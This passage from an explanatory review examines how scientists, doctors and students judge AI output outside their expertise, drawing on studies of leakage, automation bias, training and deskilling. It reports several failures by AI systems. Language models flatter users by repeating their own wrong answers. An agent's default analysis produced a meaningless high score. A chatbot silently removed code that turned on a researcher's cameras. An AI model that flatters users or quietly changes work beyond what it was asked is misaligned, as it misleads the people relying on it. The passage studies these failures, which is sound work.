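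There is little evidence that the REFORMS checklist works. Kapoor and Narayanan tried an earlier version, a list of 21 questions about leakage, on the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. But they already knew the errors, and they are not the people who would normally fill it in. They say checklists have improved reporting in some fields that adopted them, though better reporting doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. In their post on AI as Normal Technology, they are "cautiously optimistic" because of how researchers have received REFORMS, and add that a checklist won't help without a change of culture.

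Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that answering and assessing their questions takes some machine learning expertise, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Subtle leakage can go unnoticed when both authors and referees lack that expertise. If asked, the neurologist with 200 scans would say her team tested the model on separate data, because she believes it did.

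## Research work done with language models outside one's own field

The neurologist with 200 brain scans relied on a colleague to train her model. She could now give the scans to an AI agent, which is a language model that plans a task, writes the code and runs it. She could have a trained model the same afternoon, but with no machine learning specialist involved, she would have to judge the result herself.

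Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their company. Five were data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes with the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exercise came from a hiring test for data scientists, in which applicants had several days and no AI.

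The dataset described how employees worked but did not record who had left, as the instructions stated. A model learns from examples with known answers, called labels. Participants therefore had to construct a stand-in for the missing label and then work out what a model trained on it could legitimately show.

### A high score that meant nothing

In trial runs, Ma and colleagues gave the agent the instructions and let it do the whole job alone. It built the label from the same variables it then used as predictors, and the resulting model had an accuracy of about 0.90.

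Such a score is worthless. For example, suppose the agent marks employees as having left if their weekly hours in meetings fell by half, then trains a model to predict leaving from those hours. The model only has to learn the agent's rule, so it would score just as well if nobody had ever left the company.

This is a kind of leakage, but keeping each person's data on one side of the split would not reveal it, because the same rule produced every label. Asking who observed the outcome is more useful, and a scientist can do that without knowing how the model works.

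Participants handed in 20 notebooks (documents combining code, results and text). Fifteen contained a trained model, and 11 of those had this flaw. None of the 11 people who handed these in noticed it.

### What expertise in data science changed

Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science. The experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. The novices were skilled professionals working outside their own field, much like a scientist who borrows a method from another discipline.

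| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in a fully executed model with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for the validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Models with leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Could explain which variables their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could not say whether the dataset had the label | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

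Experts could explain more of what they had made, but the 29-point gap in understanding could be due to chance. The groups were small, and the gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Some experts had the highest scores in the study, but three scored zero. One data scientist gave the work to three agents at once, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

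Expertise gave little protection against the leakage. If one more expert had made the mistake, the experts' error rate would have been higher than the novices'. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. The agent's output was in the experts' own field, data science, which also includes knowing how models fail. They were therefore better equipped than a channel physiologist would be when looking at a model of her channel, but most of the experts who trained a model still missed the flaw.

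AI checks did not always catch leakage. One novice had several agents criticise each other and still handed in a complete notebook with leakage in it. Ma and colleagues also used a language model to draft marks for the notebooks. Human graders changed 15 of its 160 marks, mostly on whether the notebook's model was sound, because the drafts had sometimes overlooked leakage.

After the main task, participants worked without AI and looked for flaws in a plan and a notebook prepared by the researchers. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain tool. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero. Participants mostly found the flaws that were visible in the wording and missed those that required comparing a claim with the numbers. This suggests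 that reading an AI-written report carefully may not be enough, even without time pressure from an agent that is still producing code.

### Finishing and understanding

The novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete than the experts'. Across all participants, the seven who understood their work best handed in notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom Ma and colleagues could score (p = 0.015).

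At one extreme, a designer sent the agent only two prompts, one containing the full instructions and one asking whether the result met the requirements. He handed in a complete notebook but could not explain any of it. At the other extreme, a data scientist explored the data himself and answered every question about his work, but his notebook was only 12.5% complete.

The researchers also rated how much of the work each participant did themselves. Participants who did more tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73) but had less complete notebooks (−0.59), probably because an agent can write code faster than a person can follow it. One software engineer said that when the agent generates a lot of code at once, she struggles to understand it, let alone fix its mistakes.

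Some of the trade-off may come from the scoring. Ma and colleagues did not count questions about steps a participant had not reached, so people who built less had less to explain. The time limit also made the trade-off worse. A scientist with three weeks for an analysis can let the agent finish and then spend days examining the result in detail.

Participants' descriptions of their own habits did not reliably predict what they did. Before the session, they rated how involved they normally stay when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had claimed, and none was more involved. Experts were about as likely to overestimate their involvement as to underestimate it. Some of the difference arose because participants were rating their usual work rather than this task. Still, a scientist who says she always checks AI output may be describing what she does in her own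 field.

### Trust without better work

In this group, people with more expertise tended to be more willing to trust and delegate to AI (a correlation of 0.51), the opposite of what one would expect from Messeri and Crockett's claim. Seven of the eight experts counted as trusting, compared with seven of the 12 novices.

This is weak evidence against the claim, partly because Ma and colleagues' measure of expertise included how often people used AI for data science, and frequent users probably trust AI more. The participants also worked for a technology company, where data scientists may use such agents every day. Academic scientists with the same expertise might feel differently.

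People who trusted AI more before the session finished more confident in their output (0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied (0.53), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Trust and expertise went together, so some of this confidence may have come from expertise, and 20 people are too few to separate the two. The study also had only one sceptical expert, so it cannot show whether distrust helps people who know the subject. That participant, a data scientist, pasted in the instructions, left the work to the agent and reviewed it only superficially, like many of the trusting novices.

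Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The limitations they list are the small sample from one organisation, the single task and agent, the time limit, and their reliance on participants' own reports of their expertise and trust. The most solid result is that a current agent made a basic error by default and that most people who trained a model with it, including experts, submitted work containing the error.

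### Novices answering biology questions

Ma and colleagues compared people who all had AI. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices often scored below the best model working alone, also tested novices without AI. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between having language models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience typically did one longer coding task each, either with language models or with only the internet. They could take up to 13 hours on the longest task.

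With language models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose from about 0.05 to 0.21, while accuracy became about 3.5 times as high. The scores are low partly because some tests required people to pick every true statement from a list.

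On four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues could also compare novices who had AI with experts who did not, and the novices did better on three. They scored 0.413 against the experts' 0.310 on one and 0.277 against 0.222 on another, but 0.253 against 0.325 on a test of molecular biology. The conditions favoured the novices, who had ample time and several of the best models of mid-2025, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results are little evidence of whether a novice with AI could match an expert with AI. All the novices' scores on these tests also appear to come from the same ten people.

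The novices knew little biology, but a few had some AI expertise from testing language models and writing prompts for them. A biologist who has barely used the models might get less out of them.

Novices with AI were more confident throughout than those without it. Their confidence was slightly more accurate, but they were still far too sure of themselves. When novices said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. According to an analysis of written responses, 83% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers. Evidently, they did not always succeed in verifying answers in a subject they didn't know.

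In one of the longer tasks, everyone received the key published paper, and access to language models made no significant difference (0.534 with access, 0.582 without). Some of the benefit in other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information quickly, which a colleague in the field could also provide. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam online, so the research team stopped collecting data on that test early. This weakens the evidence that people without expertise can improve on a model's answers, because that was the test on which novices with AI beat every model alone.

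### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which success on written tasks did not carry over to the laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory for four hours a day without human guidance. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

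The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759), and neither was the difference on any single task.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, so the result does not show that language models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they actually observed in the internet group, they estimate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

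There were signs of a modest benefit. In the human cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked within the tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a large benefit.

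Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the language models became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Anyone can see when cells die or reactions fail, so participants with the models could judge them by results, but those without them had no such evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where nobody ran an experiment, participants with AI remained more confident than those without it.

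### Why written answers and bench work diverge

Beginners in a laboratory have to learn things that are hard to put into words, such as what healthy cells look like under a microscope and how to move liquid without contaminating it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show such things. Models can also interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants who could have uploaded one never did.

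A novice also has less to do when a problem comes as a test question, because an expert has already put it in the right technical terms and left out whatever is irrelevant. At the bench, the novice has to recognise that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and notice if the answer doesn't fit. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants lacked the knowledge to do this, but did not test this directly. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task, so the difficulty was not simply that people asked too little.

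Wrong answers also do more damage at the bench than on a written test, because one wrong reagent can make every later step of a procedure fail. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents from a stock list, and the models often suggested wrong ones. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct no more often.

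The length of a procedure can also make the benefit of AI harder to detect. Suppose, as a simplification, that a procedure has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 75% of the time. He will complete all ten about 6% of the time. If AI raises his success at every step to 80%, he will finish about 11% of the time. That nearly doubles the completion rate, but in a trial with 77 people per group, it means about eight people finish instead of four, a difference that chance could easily hide. This could explain how people with AI got further at almost every stage without finishing more often.

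The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Language models made novices much better at answering questions, and may have made them a little better at laboratory work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on many tasks. Unlike the participants, the zebrafish biologist has spent years doing laboratory work. If she used a language model to learn how to record from ion channels, she would still lack hands-on skill with the method, but she would know how to run a control and would suspect a reagent when everything failed at once.

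### How scientists check code they could not have written

Scientists most often have to judge model output outside their own training when they program. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 researchers at a US university and interviewed 14 of them. Many were working in a programming language they hardly knew, because a new laboratory used it, a collaborator preferred it or a former colleague had left code behind. They used tools such as ChatGPT in place of the documentation. They were usually experts on the purpose of the analysis but closer to non-specialists on the code that carried it out.

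Most interviewees were confident they would catch errors. Eleven of the 14 ran the code and looked at the output, and several read the code line by line. Four relied on the model's own explanation of its code. One accepted an unfamiliar function because the model "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien calls this check circular, since the explanation comes from the same model as the code and needs checking just as much.

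Ten interviewees gave O'Brien records of their conversations with the models, and in these she found three cases in which a researcher had missed a problem:

- A psychologist asked for code that followed the methods section of a published paper. It smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been, and a step that should have merged events close together did nothing. She only noticed when O'Brien asked about it.
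- A social scientist asked which of two checks on participants' attention to use in an online study. ChatGPT recommended one for its coding style, although the two checks gave participants different instructions.
- A life scientist asked for a new feature in the program that ran her cameras. ChatGPT also removed the part that switched the cameras on, and she lost a night of data.

The missing camera data were obvious the next morning, but the wrong smoothing window would have produced a plausible result. The psychologist had the right value in the paper in front of her, and her domain expertise would have helped only if she had compared the window with it. O'Brien's three cases cannot give an error rate because she was not looking for failures and saw only some of the conversations. She cites an earlier experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which programmers with moderate experience failed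 to spot the errors in 39% of wrong ChatGPT answers.

A larger survey, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), shows how common these ways of checking are. The paper analyses 506 accounts in which researchers, nearly all in the United States, described one time in 2025 when they used AI for programming and how they judged the result.

| How the researcher checked | Share of accounts |
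|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Some accounts mention several checks, and researchers probably did others they didn't write down, so these are minimum figures. Even so, only one account in 50 mentions another person. Running code shows only that it doesn't crash, and the psychologist's program ran without crashing.

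Researchers checked more thoroughly when they could not see from the output whether it was right. Seven of 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing described running the code as the only check, compared with 31 of 88 accounts of fixing bugs. Some researchers doing mathematical or scientific computing worked out a few values by hand or reproduced a published result. Several researchers thought they could tell whether a plot was right by looking at it, and one said "I probably accept it immediately". A plot does show whether the axis labels are right, but it can look perfect when the data behind it are wrong.

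### Confidence that does not depend on checking

Programming experience made little difference to how researchers checked the AI's output. However, those with less than about four years of experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in their own ability to do the task, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in their own ability.

This pattern comes entirely from self-confidence, so it does not support the claim that less expert people trust AI more. In these accounts, programmers' confidence in the tool did not vary with experience (a correlation of −0.01), while their confidence in doing the task alone rose with it (0.28). The result may not hold more generally, because the programmers described occasions when they had chosen to use the tool, and few people would choose one they expected to fail.

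More worryingly, researchers' confidence that they could judge the output was unrelated to which checks they mentioned or how many. It was higher among those who were confident in the tool (0.33) and in themselves (0.30). Researchers who trust ChatGPT therefore tend to feel able to judge its code, whether or not they do anything that would reveal a mistake. Some of this confidence may be reasonable, since easy tasks need little checking.

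Scientists' sense of getting more done may also be a poor guide. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covers the 868 researchers who gave these accounts. Among those who used AI for programming, the best single predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code they accepted at a time. People with less experience felt more productive, as did those who made less use of practices such as testing and code review. These links are weak, and the survey did not measure whether anyone's code was correct. People who accept long blocks may also edit them heavily afterwards. But the pattern resembles the trade-off between finishing and understanding among Ma and colleagues' participants.

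This evidence consists of what scientists say they do, plus a few cases in which O'Brien could see what they had done. There appears to be no controlled experiment in which working scientists judged a mix of right and wrong AI outputs from outside their own field and researchers counted how many of each they accepted. In 2025, O'Brien proposed a similar experiment, which would compare how many errors scientists find in code with how many they think they can find. Until someone runs such an experiment, the effect of working outside one's field on a scientist's judgement of AI can only be inferred from other groups.

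### Specialists judging AI work on their own questions

Unlike the zebrafish biologist, some researchers judge an AI system's answer to a question they have worked on themselves. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had done the original work then judged the agents' two papers and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

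Unlike most reviewers, the original authors had already tried to answer the question, so they knew which experiments were decisive and which results only looked informative. They also had both kinds of expertise, since the papers were about AI.

Both cases were rejections and neither involved a good AI paper, so they cannot show how well specialists tell good work from bad. The authors may also have judged harshly because the agents had approached the problem differently from them. But a reader from another field would have had little to go on except working code and a finished paper, and among Ma and colleagues' participants, a finished product did not indicate that the work was right.

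## What training can change

The zebrafish biologist could learn about ion channels, learn how AI models fail, or get into the habit of checking a model's answers before using them. Each should change a different part of the formula for joint accuracy. Knowing about channels should help her accept more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, and find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Knowing how models fail should help her see which predictions most need checking, such as those about proteins unlike any in the training data, but it won't give her the right answer. The habit of checking only makes her look for errors, and she may not recognise one when she sees it.

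Training can also do harm if it makes people distrust everything, so a trial has to count the correct answers they reject as well as the errors they accept.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors who had studied AI would still follow its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

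Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside the usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see unaltered recommendations and 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the doctor had received.

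| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages understate the harm because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 62% on the altered ones for both reasoning and first diagnosis. That is 23 points below the first group on reasoning and 29 points below it on first diagnosis.

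Twenty hours of training, including some on evaluating AI output critically, did not stop doctors from following wrong advice. But the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The trained doctors lost 14 points to the errors. If untrained doctors would have lost 25, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If they would have lost only 8, perhaps because they trusted ChatGPT less to begin with, it made things worse. To find out, the researchers would have needed to randomise doctors to take the course or not, as well as to receive sound or flawed advice.

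The trial also had no group working without AI, so the loss is relative to doctors' performance with good AI advice, not their unaided judgement.

An earlier trial in Pakistan did have such a group, but it trained everybody. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The abstract's conclusion that there is a "critical need for AI education" doesn't follow, because the trial compared having a model with not having one. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so training had not taught them to get the most out of it.

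*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that added help at the moment of decision. Its 72 participants, who had all had AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

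This is promising, but the doctors may simply have deferred to the traffic light. The light probably also did better on planted errors than it would in practice, because ChatGPT had not made these mistakes itself and the other models had no particular reason to share them. A mistake that all the models make would get a green light.

### Short lessons on how language models fail

Two studies of school pupils come closer to testing the effect of training, because some participants did not receive it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year students in Estonia to read one of two texts. One described ChatGPT in general terms. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. The students then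 solved eight maths puzzles. They could use ChatGPT's recommendation for each puzzle, but it was wrong for four of them.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models fail and had pupils practise predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer, and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

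In the table, a "good" suggestion is a right answer for the Estonian students and a complete prompt for the French pupils.

| Group | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted bad suggestions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, general text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonia, text on failures | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

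The Estonian text made students more suspicious without making them better judges. The fall in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance, while the fall in accepted right answers was statistically significant. ChatGPT was right on only half the puzzles, which favors students who reject more of its answers. If it had been right on nine out of ten, students would, at these rates, have rejected 16 more right answers per 100 puzzles and avoided less than one wrong answer.

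Reading about failures also made the students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but did not improve their ability to use it.

The French pupils did better. Those who had attended the workshop rejected more of the incomplete prompts and only slightly more of the complete ones, although the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who had not attended. Their final scores were modestly higher.

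The comparison is weaker than the Estonian one because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Clerc and colleagues also left out another 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. Still, the workshop problems and the test covered different subjects, so the pupils seem to have learned something more general than the answers to the exercises.

The workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the reading, and judging a prompt is different from judging an answer, so the comparison doesn't show that practice works and reading does not. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance.

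People's ratings of their own AI skills are a poor substitute for observing how they use AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. But the French pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

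Knowing the general risks of AI may not help people decide whether to rely on a particular answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks of using language models for health questions lowered people's trust, but only those who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on a model. Those who knew less lost more trust. Simply urging people to be sceptical tended to make them worse at classifying images, according to TRR 318, a German research centre.

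Nobody knows how much AI training is enough. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, describes people with moderate AI literacy as the best calibrated and suggests that very heavy users may rely on AI too much. But in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate AI background switched most readily to the algorithm's answer.

### Learning a subject with AI present

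More and more people will acquire domain expertise with an AI model at hand. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. They varied whether the novices saw the AI's predictions, and the features behind them, during teaching, during practice on real cases, or both.

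| AI during training | AI during practice | Accuracy in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

The researchers estimate that experienced radiologists get 78–93% of comparable cases right. The novices in the last row were close to expert accuracy, but only with the AI's help. The second row is better evidence of learning, because those novices no longer had the AI when they practised and still scored three points higher than the group that never had it.

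He and colleagues also report that, among novices who had the AI in practice, those who had also trained with it accepted its right answers 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. They accepted its wrong answers 35% of the time, compared with 33%, which was not a significant difference. Training with the AI therefore made novices more likely to accept its right answers without making them noticeably more likely to accept its wrong ones, which the Estonian text failed to do. Novices who had the AI only in practice raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, which is a warning for people who first use AI after their training.

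In a second experiment, some novices had the AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases and worked without it on the last 15, where they were 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had it. Novices who had seen only the AI's probabilities in training, without the features, reached 82% accuracy unaided, five points above the same control group.

People who learn from the same model may all learn the same mistakes, which would make a second opinion less useful. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. He and colleagues drew random committees of three from their participants, with the third voting only if the first two disagreed, and measured how far each committee fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would give. In the first experiment, the shortfall was 0.06 for novices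 without AI, 0.07 for those who had it only in training, and 0.02 for both groups that had it in practice.

Practising with the AI made novices' errors more varied, but having it only in training may have made their errors slightly more alike. He and colleagues also report that an index of shared errors fell from 47 without AI to 21 with AI throughout. That index is less informative because it counts how many other people made the same mistake, so it falls whenever people make fewer mistakes. The committees were also simulated, whereas real colleagues would talk to each other.

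A trial at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. Anthropic sells such an assistant, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

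The tasks may explain the difference. The novices in He and colleagues' study saw a probability but still had to read the scan and decide, whereas a coding assistant can write the whole program. The researchers think the mental effort of reading and deciding makes learning possible, but they did not test this. If they are right, the zebrafish biologist would learn more about channels by making her own prediction for each mutation and comparing it with the model's than by asking a chatbot for a summary.

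When people learn with AI, feeling that they have learned is a poor guide to whether they have. In a randomised trial, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students exam questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones, or none (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and misleading ones lowered it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that students' confidence still rose with AI assistance.

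### Losing a skill after learning it

Experts can also get worse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, on the live video. The doctors could use it on some days and not on others.

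Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the AI system was introduced, covering 1,443 patients according to a summary of the paper. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex.

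The main objection is that the researchers compared two periods, with different patients in each, and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Anything else that lowered detection in the later period would also look like a loss of skill. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the system arrived in late 2021. The later period therefore fell in a pandemic winter, when different people may have been coming for colonoscopies. The study had no comparison centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. Nobody knows how many adenomas doctors missed, so the detection rate could have fallen because patients were healthier or because doctors were less careful.

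Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the limits of an observational study, and one of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The evidence is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

If the fall is real, the more likely explanation is that the doctors looked less hard once they were used to having the system flag growths for them. Doctors with this much experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. The researchers suggest that doctors may become less motivated and focused. Losing the habit of checking would be easier to reverse than losing knowledge. Knowledge may go too, over longer periods. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software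 for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, could not remember how to do several routine tasks.

An obvious precaution for scientists is to do some of the work without the model, but Mori says deskilling has no established solution.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The most common advice for keeping an independent opinion is to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy, since answering first made no significant difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiments.

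Some medical students now learn to do this as part of their course. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, describe an exercise for second-year students who have not yet started working on the wards. It begins with a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. Students then open a web application, read a patient's case and rank the possible diagnoses. They get a chatbot only after that, and can discuss the case with it before ranking the diagnoses again. Finally, they rate how much the AI influenced them. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion afterwards.

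Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate, and 94 did not change. The students who started out weakest gained most, as one would expect, since they had the most room to improve. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

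Because this pilot had no comparison group, it cannot show whether the lecture helped or whether answering first protected students from the chatbot's errors. Its main value for teaching is the record of each student's answers before and after using the chatbot. A student can see from it that the chatbot led her to abandon the right diagnosis, which a lecture could not have told her.

Answering first can also backfire with a chatbot, because language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people with little chatbot experience rank items by their usefulness for survival in an emergency. The participants then discussed the problem with GPT-4o and gave a final ranking. The more wrong items a person had ranked highly at first, the more wrong items the model recommended. The more of a person's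 own errors the model repeated, the worse the final ranking was. Users may mistake this kind of agreement for an independent second opinion.

Koyuturk and colleagues then showed everyone a video about AI and sycophancy. Half also learned to keep their assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence, while the rest learned general prompting skills. After the specific training, the model was less likely to rank a person's wrong items in the same positions as the person did. But it repeated just as many wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no better. The zebrafish biologist should therefore write her prediction in her notebook and keep it out of the prompt.

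The method also suits some kinds of work better than others, because it needs a question with an answer that a person can commit to. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods on decisions, and less on writing tools. A scientist who asks for a first draft because she doesn't know how to begin has nothing to compare it with.

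The habit of checking also seems to depend on more than motivation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions it received. People got 27% right without AI and 9% with its advice. Paying people who had the advice to be accurate raised their score only to 16%. It also raised the share willing to admit that they did not know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% among people who had no AI.

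### Practice on planted errors

People in most trades learn to spot faults by practising on examples and finding out whether they were right. A course could teach people to check AI outputs the same way, by having students judge a mix of sound outputs and outputs with planted errors, then showing them the answers. No published trial appears to have given people this kind of practice and later compared them with an untrained group on new outputs. The French workshop comes closest, since its pupils practised judging answers and then moved on to different problems.

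An experiment with images of white blood cells shows that practice can change people's confidence without changing their skill. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images, learning the answer after each one. They then practised with predictions from an AI model that was right about 94% of the time, and finally judged new images without AI or feedback.

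Each participant saw the model's predictions as plain categories, as probabilities that matched the model's accuracy, or as more hesitant probabilities that understated it. Participants' accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, from about 70% or a little less. Calibration error, the gap between how sure people are and how often they are right, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group shown the hesitant probabilities and hardly changed in the other two.

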